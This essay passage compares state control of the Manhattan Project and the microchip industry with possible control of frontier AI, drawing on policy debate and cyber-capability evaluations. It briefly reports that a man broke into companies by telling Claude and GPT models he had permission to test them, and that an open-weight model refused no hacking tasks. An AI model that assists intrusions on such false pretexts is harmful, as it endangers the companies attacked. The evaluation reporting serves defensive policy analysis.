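Vannevar Bush, who directed Roosevelt's wartime science effort, guessed in December 1942 that the bomb would cost $400 million. It ended up costing about $2 billion, a little under 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the whole war. Most of the money went on factories. By the end of 1945 the plants at Oak Ridge had cost $1.19 billion and those at Hanford $390 million, while the laboratory at Los Alamos had cost $74 million, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

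The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but the project needed more people than that in total, as the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) shows in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*. Builders at Hanford left at an average rate of 20 per cent a month, so contractors constantly had to replace them. A once-secret personnel report records about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein puts the number up to August 1945 at about 485,000. He had to estimate turnover, and some people may have been hired twice, but "about half a million" is probably the better answer to how many people it took to build the bomb.

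### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The wartime system relied on contracts and emergency money. After the war, Congress had to decide who would own the plants, materials and knowledge. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved control from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian body with five members appointed by the president.

The Act made the Commission the sole owner of fissile material, the uranium-235 and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The government would also own the plants that produced it, though companies could still mine and process uranium ore. There were good security reasons for this part of the law. A few pounds of plutonium can destroy a city, and inspectors can weigh and count it, so ownership gave the state a practical means of control.

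The rules on information went further. An early version of the bill would have released atomic knowledge "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but Congress replaced that section with one on controlling information. The final law created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe.

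Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. If a physicist with no government contract and no access to secret files works out a better way to set off a nuclear bomb, the calculation is restricted data before any official has seen it. How far this can bind private citizens is still unclear. In 1979 the government used the law to get a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeal court ruled on the doctrine.

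The Act, formally the *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585* (1946), also restricted patents. Section 11 barred new patents on inventions useful only for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons, revoked existing ones, and promised their owners just compensation. Owners of other patents could keep them but could not enforce them against anyone who used the invention to produce fissile material. In *Patents and Atomic Energy*, Newman and Miller, who had both helped draft the law, describe a direct conflict between security and private property. The patent rules removed much of a company's reason to spend its own money on atomic research.

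The Commission kept the wartime contractors, as Congress had intended. In its ninth semiannual report, the Atomic Energy Commission (1951) compared its relationship with the big operators to that between a company's head office and its branches. The Commission advanced them money, set production targets and audited their accounts. The government owned the houses and shops in Oak Ridge, Richland (the town beside Hanford) and Los Alamos, where more than 60,000 people lived. Companies operated at their own risk only in areas such as uranium mining, radiation instruments and compounds containing radioactive isotopes. The Commission also admitted that its contractors were learning things their competitors could not, and tried to bring in more firms to spread the advantage.

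### Letting companies back in

By the early 1950s the case for a complete monopoly had weakened. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts* identifies the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 as a turning point in American politics. Keeping reactor designs from American companies did little to stop a country that already had bombs. Britain and the Soviet Union were also building power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted the United States to lead in peaceful uses. Since 1950, American companies had been offering to finance reactors themselves.

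The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build, own and operate reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them, and Congress began to end this arrangement only in 1964. Companies could apply for access to restricted data, and they could again patent civilian inventions. The current statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, bans patents only on inventions whose sole use is in atomic weapons.

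Permission was not enough, because the insurance problem that Groves had faced in 1942 remained. Insurers formed pools to share the risk but would offer only $60 million of cover per reactor. A government study in 1957 estimated that a worst-case accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Few companies would risk bankruptcy to enter a business that had yet to make any money.

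Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act. The operator of a large reactor had to buy the $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The law capped everyone's combined liability at the total, $560 million. In the study's worst case, that would have covered 8 per cent of the property damage, and victims would have borne the rest unless Congress voted more money. DuPont's indemnity had put the whole risk on taxpayers, whereas Price-Anderson divided it among insurers, taxpayers and the people who lived near reactors. Congress meant the law to last ten years but has renewed it ever since.

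### What the government gained

The clearest gain was speed. The first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb test, which used plutonium from Hanford, followed in July 1945. DuPont's experts had thought that even regular production was unlikely by then. Nearly all of that speed was due to the state, because no company would have built these plants for itself without a commercial customer or an insurer. Private engineers still made an essential contribution with the extra fuel tubes.

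The speed came partly from paying for several methods at once and accepting waste, and partly from good timing. As Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* points out, physicists had worked out the essentials of fission by about the summer of 1942, and the remaining work was mostly engineering towards a clear goal. A government that spent as freely on a problem whose basic science was still missing could not expect the same result.

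### What secrecy cost

*We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) is the strongest criticism of the project as a model. Wellerstein wrote it after noticing how often people called for a new Manhattan Project, for everything from cancer to nutritional supplements. He thinks they mean little more than a large government investment and forget that secrecy affected every part of the original.

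Secrecy kept Congress from overseeing the project. Bush warned Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy, so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman. The cost rose to five times Bush's estimate with almost no outside scrutiny. Overruns were to be expected in something so new, but nobody independent could check whether they were reasonable.

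Secrecy also slowed the work it was meant to protect. Engineers were told what to build but not why, and the parties to the Hanford memorandum agreed that secrecy had "adversely affected speed, quality and assurance of performance". Nor did secrecy keep the design of the plutonium bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed it to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Fuchs had official clearance and worked at the government's own site, so government ownership did not stop him. Wellerstein doubts that secrecy did much even against Germany and Japan, whose spy networks in America were too weak to notice the leaks that did occur.

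The scientists lost influence over what they had made. In the Jeffries Report of 1944, physicists on the Manhattan Project claimed a "moral responsibility" to inform the public and to work for international control of nuclear energy, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive*. In 1945 a group in Chicago tried to reopen the question of using the bomb on Japan. Officials never took their proposals seriously, Wellerstein writes, and fewer than a dozen people decided wartime policy. But scientists were divided, and four of the most senior, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. An open debate might therefore have led to the same outcome, but secrecy kept the public and most of the people who built the bomb out of the decision.

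### Civilian power and contamination

The monopoly probably delayed civilian nuclear power, but it is hard to say by how much. For eight years American companies could not own a power reactor or patent much of what they might learn from building one. But engineers also had difficult technical problems to solve, coal was cheap, and the armed forces had first claim on uranium. The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957, more than a year after Britain's Calder Hall. Calder Hall was also a state project, and it made plutonium for weapons as well as electricity, so it is poor evidence that private ownership would have been faster.

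The damage at Hanford is easier to see. The 1943 memorandum predicted 25 million gallons of radioactive waste for each year of full operation, which the plant would have to store indefinitely because it was too dangerous to put in the river or the ground. Hanford made plutonium for more than forty years, and when it stopped, about 56 million gallons of waste remained in 177 underground tanks. Officials believe 67 of those tanks have leaked. Operators also released vast amounts of less contaminated liquid into the soil. Officials estimate the remaining clean-up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, many times the inflation-adjusted cost of building the wartime plant.

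Most of that waste dates from the Cold War, so the wartime emergency can't excuse it. For nearly three decades the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both producing the material and keeping its own plants safe, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking. The indemnities left contractors with little money at stake. Smaller sites had problems too. The Department of Energy's *Authority Review Metal Fabrication Contractor Sites* shows officials working out, decades later, whether they had the legal power to clean up private workshops that had handled metal for the project.

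### When another such project would make sense

Wellerstein would reserve another Manhattan Project for a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb seemed to be. Some advocates of a state AI project believe they face such a threat. For other purposes, Wellerstein considers the Human Genome Project a better model, because government laboratories, universities and companies worked together on it to create tools that others could use.

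His exception helps distinguish the wartime project from the monopoly that followed. In 1942 the danger appeared extreme, no company would act alone, and a lighter measure would not have produced a bomb in time, so the government had good reason to build and own the plants. After the war it had good reason to keep control of fissile material, but less reason to treat a private physicist's calculations as state secrets or withhold reactors from industry.

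The wartime case for building the bomb weakened before the bomb was ready. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg confirming that Germany had no serious bomb programme. By then the plants were running and the planners had turned their attention to Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a Los Alamos physicist who had joined to deter Hitler, left the project the next month, but almost everyone else stayed.

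## Whether AI resembles nuclear technology

Some AI developers compare the technology to nuclear weapons. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison is awkward for Anthropic because Congress responded to the atomic bomb by putting a whole industry under state ownership. The technology analyst Ben Thompson took the comparison seriously in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, which he wrote in March after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract limits on military uses of Claude.

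### Thompson's prediction and the replies

Thompson calls international law fake because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. In his view, what matters is force, and nuclear weapons change what force can do. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. If AI becomes that powerful, a company that builds it and keeps the final say over its use is creating a power base that could rival the US military. Thompson argues that the US government will not let an AI company dictate terms, just as it would not let a private maker of nuclear weapons do so. He thinks that unless Anthropic accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

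All of this is conditional. Thompson says that current models obviously can't rival the military, and that he doesn't want to see Anthropic destroyed.

His prediction is plausible, though the nuclear precedent supports it less than it seems to. No American company ever set terms for the use of the bomb, but none tried to, and none had invented the bomb with its own money. How the U.S. government would have treated such a company is unknown.

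Even a correct prediction would not show that the government was right. The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) argues that Thompson slips from describing how powerful actors behave to telling everyone else to accept it. Thompson does write that "might still makes right", but he also argues, without appealing to force, that voters can remove a president or a Congress but not Amodei. That is a good reason for elected politicians to write the rules, but a much weaker one for officials to punish a company over a contract. The technology writer John Gruber (2026), who reads the column as a case against rule by corporations, points out that Congress was absent from the affair.

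Wiblin also doubts that fear of private superweapons explains what officials did. If officials had believed that AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, they would have dealt with the whole industry, worried about leaks to China, asked Congress for new powers and tried to keep AI researchers on their side. Instead, they singled out the one company that had refused their terms. Executive Order 14409 did address the whole industry three months later, but voluntary testing is a mild response to companies suspected of building such weapons.

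The economics writer Noah Smith gives Thompson's prediction a firmer moral basis in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state can no longer make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it. For that reason, he says, American law lets people own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs, and it should treat an AI system as powerful as a bomb the same way. This argument supports limits on every company that could build such a system, but it doesn't settle what officials should do about a company that can't yet. Smith also quotes the writer Dean Ball, who thinks the Pentagon had a fair complaint but could have just cancelled the contract. Ball argues that by threatening the company's survival, the Pentagon showed every business that its property is private only until the state wants it.

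Erik Torenberg's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026) poses the moral question through a thought experiment in which a private company calls President Truman in 1945 and offers him atomic bombs with a kill switch that disarms them over cities. The company keeps its own bombs and can turn the switch off. Torenberg, who works for the technology venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks anyone who objects to the government taking control has to explain who else deserves such power.

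Dwarkesh Patel replies to arguments of this kind in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He says a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy and also produced aerial bombing and chemical weapons. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons, and did not let the state requisition any factory it liked. Truman's imaginary caller is also the only supplier, while the Pentagon could have gone to half a dozen of Anthropic's competitors. Patel accepts that if only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead was insurmountable, it should not be private. He and Thompson therefore disagree mainly about how many companies will be able to build the strongest systems.

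A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026) accepts the prediction but gives nearly the opposite advice. Its author trusts AI companies more than any administration, but expects a government with no say to "lunge and take over the whole thing". The post recommends giving officials a limited, permanent role that improves safety somewhat. This seems a sensible use of Thompson's argument because it treats a takeover as a danger to plan for.

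### Destructive power and the evidence from Mythos

How far the prediction applies depends on which features AI shares with nuclear technology. The most important feature is destructive power. One bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima, and no AI model has done anything comparable. Smith worries that within the next few years an AI agent could help an angry teenager obtain an engineered virus, which might kill more people than a bomb. The public evidence of AI's destructive power is strongest for hacking, and much of it concerns a single model.

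Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public, on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company shared the model through Project Glasswing with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme included up to $100 million in usage credits and was meant to give defenders a head start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction, partly because he expected similar abilities to spread soon.

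In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, also reported continued improvement on hacking puzzles and a significant gain on simulated attacks with many steps. Officials in several countries met banks to discuss the risk. Within weeks, the alarm had eased. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security specialists thought the alarm was overblown, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that such models still needed people to direct them and check their findings.

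Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) resolves much of this disagreement by separating two skills. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then develop an exploit, which uses that weakness to make the software do something its owner didn't authorise. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

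The gain in discovering flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on finding flaws, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

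This is enough to make some AI models security-sensitive. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities become widely available, software makers will have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Mythos is still far less destructive than a nuclear bomb, and it can also repair the flaws it exploits. Giving it to fifty companies might therefore make people safer, which giving them plutonium would not. A government that kept such a model for its spies would leave the same flaws open in its own country's hospitals and banks.

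The evidence supports testing models for particular dangerous skills and giving defenders access to the strongest models first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the second approach "differential access." Its publisher, IAPS, is a think tank that wants officials to treat these skills as a national security risk. Justifying heavier control would require evidence of a much more destructive model.

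### Scarce materials and easy copies

Every atomic bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium, which only large and expensive plants can make. Frontier AI also has scarce inputs. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists advanced chip factories, the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, electricity, and elite engineers who number only in the hundreds. A government that controls some of these can slow a rival.

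But chips are only partly like plutonium. They have so many ordinary uses that no state could own them all, the way the Atomic Energy Commission owned plutonium. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but running a finished copy takes far fewer, so chip controls can delay a rival state but do little about a model already in circulation. China can also work around shortages by using larger numbers of older chips and more efficient methods, according to former diplomat Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Thompson adds that cutting off the supply carries a military risk, because China's dependence on chips from TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, gives it a reason not to attack the island.

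The two technologies differ most in how easily they can be copied. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make the plutonium. A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download. Users can remove the safeguards from these open-weight models, and nobody can recall the models after release.

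Government testers have measured how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months in 2025. That same month NIST, the US standards agency, reported how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed in a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

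Moonshot published the weights of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi refused none of the hacking tasks. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic had attributed similar abilities to another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3.

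These results favour Patel's forecast over Thompson's, at least for hacking, because no company has kept a lead for long. They also show the limits of secrecy, since the US government can protect the weights of American models but can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing its own. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on stronger defences. He is probably right about the long run, but a delay of five months is useful if software makers use it to repair flaws.

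Open weights can make a government less dependent on its suppliers. Jared Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a state that holds a model's weights can use the model on its own terms, since no vendor can withdraw it. If an open-weight model is good enough for the job, the armed forces have less reason to compel a company that won't sell.

AI capabilities are harder to detect than nuclear weapons. Distant instruments can pick up a test explosion, but nobody can tell from outside a data centre what the models in it can do. Misuse can also look like ordinary work. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, telling the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. A legitimate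 tester might have typed the same requests. Officials therefore need access to a closed model to know what it can do, and developers need to know who their customers are to prevent misuse.

### Civilian value and private money

Nuclear reactors have everyday uses and bombs don't, and the law could separate the two. From 1954, companies ran reactors while the state kept the weapons. Nobody can separate the everyday and dangerous uses of Anthropic's Mythos model that way. Anthropic says the model's strength in cybersecurity comes directly from its general skill with software, so a version that couldn't find flaws would also be worse at fixing them.

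Smith compares AI agents to cars, which can kill a crowd but are allowed by governments because the economy depends on them. He still finds it strange that agents have almost no public oversight, since drivers need licences. The comparison suggests rules for particular uses and users, such as a ban on launching cyberattacks or identity checks for customers who want the strongest hacking tools. State control of the whole model would also restrict all its harmless uses.

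Treating AI as a weapon could also put people off its harmless uses. Chessen and Martell count only 11 deaths from nuclear power in the United States over 70 years, and partly blame the industry's slow growth on its association with the bomb. They fear that secret, military AI development would make the public equally suspicious of AI. High costs also held back nuclear power, but the warning is reasonable because AI depends on millions of people choosing to use it.

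Who paid for a technology affects who owns it. The US government paid for the wartime plants, so in 1946 Congress was mostly deciding what to do with public property. Private investors have paid for frontier AI. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina doubted that any single AI project would get funding comparable to the Manhattan Project's, which they put at about $30 billion in today's money. They were right about governments but did not foresee how much companies would spend. Ferguson writes of capital spending of up to $9 trillion over the next five years. He notes that the US government's AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million, less than some senior researchers earn at a top company.

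A state that wanted to own frontier AI would therefore have to buy or seize it, and would have few experts of its own to run it. It could build a good testing centre for a tiny fraction of the cost.

### Pace and the missing finish line

Congress wrote the 1946 Act after Hiroshima, when it knew what the bomb could do. AI abilities are changing while officials write the rules. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The shorter doubling time implies 5.9-fold growth in a year, rather than 2.8-fold. A threshold that covers only the most dangerous models today might cover ordinary products next year, or miss a danger that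 nobody thought to test for. Legislators would do better to create a testing body that can revise its thresholds every few months than to write a list of forbidden abilities into a statute.

The Manhattan Project also had a clear endpoint, since everyone on the project knew after the first test in New Mexico that it had succeeded. Martin and Halina point out that researchers don't agree on how they would recognise artificial general intelligence, and that is still true. They also warned that a crash programme would be risky because scientists didn't understand the principles of intelligence. That objection is weaker now, because developers have since found that more computing power reliably produces better models even without that understanding.

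The AI race has no clear finish line, so a government that used emergency powers to control AI companies until it had "won" could always say that the race wasn't over. Even the Manhattan Project, which had a clear goal, outlasted the German threat. Congress could reduce this danger by giving any such power an expiry date, or by tying it to a narrower task whose completion can be checked, such as repairing a known set of flaws in the electricity grid.

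### AI as a general-purpose technology

Martin and Halina think the electrical grid is a better comparison for AI than the nuclear bomb. The grid grew piece by piece, mostly began in private hands, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Its effects were everywhere but spread thinly. Economists call this kind of technology general-purpose, meaning that many industries can use and improve it.

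On this view, being first matters less than using the technology well. Chessen and Martell reject the idea that artificial general intelligence will be a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage just by existing. They follow Jeffrey Ding, co-author of *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, who argues that a country's technological power depends mainly on how widely it spreads new technology through its economy and society. For example, a country that uses slightly weaker models in all its factories and hospitals could gain more than one that keeps the best model in a secret laboratory.

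Chessen and Martell still want a public AI programme modelled on Apollo, the American Moon-landing project, which they say cost about as large a share of national income each year as the Manhattan Project. That share would be about $100 billion today. The money would go to education, energy, shared data, safety research and local offices that help small businesses use AI. They also want to protect models from theft and to test them for security threats.

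The comparison with electricity works well for economic power over decades. It is less helpful for sudden dangers, because AI can find thousands of flaws in other people's software and electricity generation has no similar capability. A general-purpose technology can still produce particular weapons, and Patel's own example, industrialisation, eventually led to nuclear bombs. If a model gave one country a way to defeat another's defences within a year, a slow advantage in productivity would come too late to help.

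For now, the evidence fits the general-purpose view better. Even Thompson adopts this view on policy. He favours open-source AI because he thinks the best defence against AI is more AI, an argument hardly anyone would make about nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. It recommends resilience, the ability to withstand failures and attacks. Repairing software faster would be useful whichever view is correct.

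### Controls that the likeness supports

Nuclear power stations are a better model for AI regulation than nuclear weapons. Anthropic suggests in its safety roadmap, quoted by Patel, that rules for the most advanced AI may need to be "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to current practice in software. Ferguson describes how every American nuclear utility joined a new industry safety body after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The companies kept their reactors, and a government regulator backed the arrangement.

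Patel is wary of this approach because, he argues, phrases such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that an administration could use them against a model that criticised its tariffs. His objection is a good reason to define dangerous abilities narrowly. For example, regulators could test whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network. The result would not depend on what the model says about politics, and outside experts could repeat the test.

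The case for securing model weights is that whoever steals them gains the capability, as with plutonium. This is the one important similarity between the two. Without theft, rivals have recently taken about four to seven months to match the best closed models at hacking. Stealing a model's weights on the day it is finished would eliminate that lag. The government can help by warning companies about foreign spies and setting security standards for their data centres.

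The comparison gives much less support to a new version of the 1946 Act. Officials can't count and lock up AI models as they did plutonium. A law that made AI research secret from the moment it was produced would be even harder to justify, because the knowledge has already spread around the world. Chessen and Martell expect that trying to restrict it would probably fail and would slow American progress.

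The analogy also does not yet justify forcing a company to let the military use its model for everything the law allows, because the Pentagon has other suppliers. The case for compulsion would be stronger if a single company had a long and growing lead in an ability that tests had shown could overwhelm a country's defences. Officials would have some warning of this if they kept measuring the gap between the best model and its closest competitors.

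## Microchips: the military as customer and research partner

The US government was mainly a customer of the microchip industry, not an owner. A microchip, or integrated circuit, puts several transistors (tiny electronic switches) and the connections between them on one piece of silicon. In the early 1960s, the armed forces and the space agency, NASA, bought nearly every microchip that American companies made, while the companies kept their factories and patents.

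The US government was also far less secretive about semiconductors than about atomic energy. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in late 1947, little more than a year after Congress had put private atomic research under secrecy rules. According to Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, Bell's managers worried that the armed forces would classify the transistor too. They showed it to military researchers in June 1948, partly to find out, and the officers did not ask for it to be classified. In 1951 the armed forces paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a Bell Labs symposium on the transistor. After settling an antitrust case in 1956, AT&T licensed its transistor patents to anyone at nominal rates.

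### Missiles and the Moon

The armed forces needed electronics small, light and reliable enough to guide a missile, and would pay very high prices for them. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built an integrated circuit in 1958. In 1959 Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Fairchild Semiconductor, designed a version that was easier to manufacture. Mowery writes that the armed forces paid for little of Kilby's research, and Noyce recalled in the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History* (1975) that they paid for none of Fairchild's work on the chip.

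The Air Force had funded research into a different idea, "molecular engineering", which aimed to build electronic devices almost atom by atom. Noyce thought the concept was probably wrong, because electronics engineers had always done better by combining simple parts. But he accepted that the military's wish for miniature components had been one of Fairchild's main motives. Mowery compares the prospect of large orders to a prize that led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on a product the military would want.

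Early chips were expensive because one bad transistor could ruin a whole circuit. *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* (2001) explains that even if 90 per cent of transistors worked, only about 12 per cent of circuits with 20 transistors would (0.9 to the 20th power). Most civilian customers could wire separate transistors together for less.

In *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper, Slomovic (1988) credits two government decisions with moving chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use Fairchild's chips. Soon afterwards the Air Force chose chips for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. Texas Instruments won a contract that autumn to develop 13 custom circuits for the missile, according to the Computer History Museum. Fairchild shipped about 100,000 devices for Apollo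 in 1964.

Other buyers soon followed, as these figures from the website History of Computer Communications show:

| Year | Government share of US chip shipments |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% |
| 1963 | 94% |
| 1964 | 85% |
| 1965 | 72% |
| 1966 | 53% |
| 1967 | 43% |
| 1968 | 37% |

The government's share fell because civilian sales grew faster than government purchases did. Another set of figures, which Mowery reproduces, puts the 1965 share at 55 per cent but has the same trend. In that set, total sales rose from $4 million in 1962 to $413 million in 1969 and $2.08 billion in 1978, while the government's share fell to 36 per cent and then 10 per cent. Government purchases therefore grew from $4 million to about $149 million and then $208 million.

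Popular accounts sometimes overstate NASA's role. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats a claim that NASA was buying 60 per cent of American chips by the mid-1960s. That can't be right for 1965, because the whole government bought at most 72 per cent that year and Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single customer.

The average cost of a chip fell by 96 per cent, from $32 in 1961 to $1.25 in 1971, according to FedTech. Much of the fall came from companies gaining experience in making chips. Each time their cumulative output of early semiconductor devices doubled, the cost of making one fell by 20 to 30 per cent. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, would cut the cost by 89 to 97 per cent. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) projected a similar fall in the average price, from $20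 in 1963 to $1 in 1970.

Civilian demand for chips would probably have come without the missiles, but later, and nobody can say how much later. It developed more slowly than Noyce and his colleague Gordon Moore had expected, and Fairchild eventually cut its prices until a chip cost less than the separate parts it replaced. Until then, companies needed customers for expensive chips while they learned to make cheap ones. According to American Affairs, the Defense Department and NASA were almost the only customers for the first four years. The government bought the chips for its guidance computers, and cheaper chips for the rest of the economy were an unplanned result.

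The military's buying rules also made the industry more competitive. European defence ministries gave most of their contracts to established suppliers, but the American armed forces bought from companies with little or no record of military work. In 1959 newer firms, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, received only 22 per cent of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63 per cent of semiconductor sales.

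The armed forces also required a "second source" for each part, another American company that could make an identical one, so that one supplier's problems would not delay a missile. To comply, a company had to share its designs and some of its manufacturing methods with a competitor. The inventor lost some of its advantage, but the military got a safer supply and the know-how spread through the industry.

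### Why Noyce limited military research money

Noyce was glad to sell chips to the government but wary of letting it pay for his research. He recalled that military money never covered more than 4 per cent of the Fairchild laboratory's research spending. Moore estimated in early 1963 that government contracts had made up about 5 per cent of the laboratory's effort the year before, though he thought they had provided "invaluable experience".

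The policy followed from Noyce's expectation that commercial computers would become the largest use for chips. He expected the high prices of military sales to help pay for development until chips were cheap enough for civilian buyers. A customer who funds research, unlike one who buys finished chips, helps decide what the company's best engineers work on next. Harry Sello, who worked with Noyce, recalled that Fairchild chose government projects only when the work would also help its commercial products.

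Fairchild decided not to bid on Minuteman II because the Air Force wanted circuits with unproven features on a schedule that Noyce thought impossible. Texas Instruments took the contract. According to Noyce, the work occupied the company's entire capability for a couple of years, which let Fairchild make great progress against it in the civilian market.

Noyce was describing a rival's mistake more than a decade later, so he may have exaggerated it. Texas Instruments had seen the chip's civilian potential early and had built a computer to demonstrate it. The company probably lost a head start with civilian customers because of the Minuteman work, but it was still a leading chipmaker in the late 1980s.

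Some military work helped Fairchild's civilian business. A contract with Autonetics, which was responsible for Minuteman's guidance system, made Fairchild document its manufacturing processes and build production lines for highly reliable parts, which civilian customers also wanted. The contract's quality demands improved Fairchild's existing products, whereas the Minuteman II contract would have required the company to make different ones.

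Fairchild could be selective because profits from its commercial transistors paid for its work on chips. A company with no other income would have found it much harder to turn down the Air Force.

### When the military became a small customer

By the 1970s, military chips often performed worse than civilian ones, although they withstood heat and vibration better. Chipmakers released new civilian products quickly, while military programmes took so long that their parts were out of date on delivery.

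In 1980 the Pentagon launched the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme, which paid chipmakers, equipment manufacturers and weapons companies to develop fast military chips together. It was planned to last six years and cost a little over $200 million, but it lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives. Mowery argues that this happened because the government had little influence over an industry that by then worked mainly for commercial customers.

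The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) agrees that VHSIC produced no major advances, but credits it with encouraging chipmakers to do more long-term research. That may be true, but the Pentagon had paid for a much more specific result, and Japanese competition gave chipmakers their own reasons to plan ahead.

Frontier AI firms resemble the chipmakers of 1980 more than those of 1962. Anthropic already earns billions from a wide range of customers, so military orders alone would not give the Pentagon the influence it once had over young chip companies. That may be one reason officials have turned to stronger powers.

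### SEMATECH

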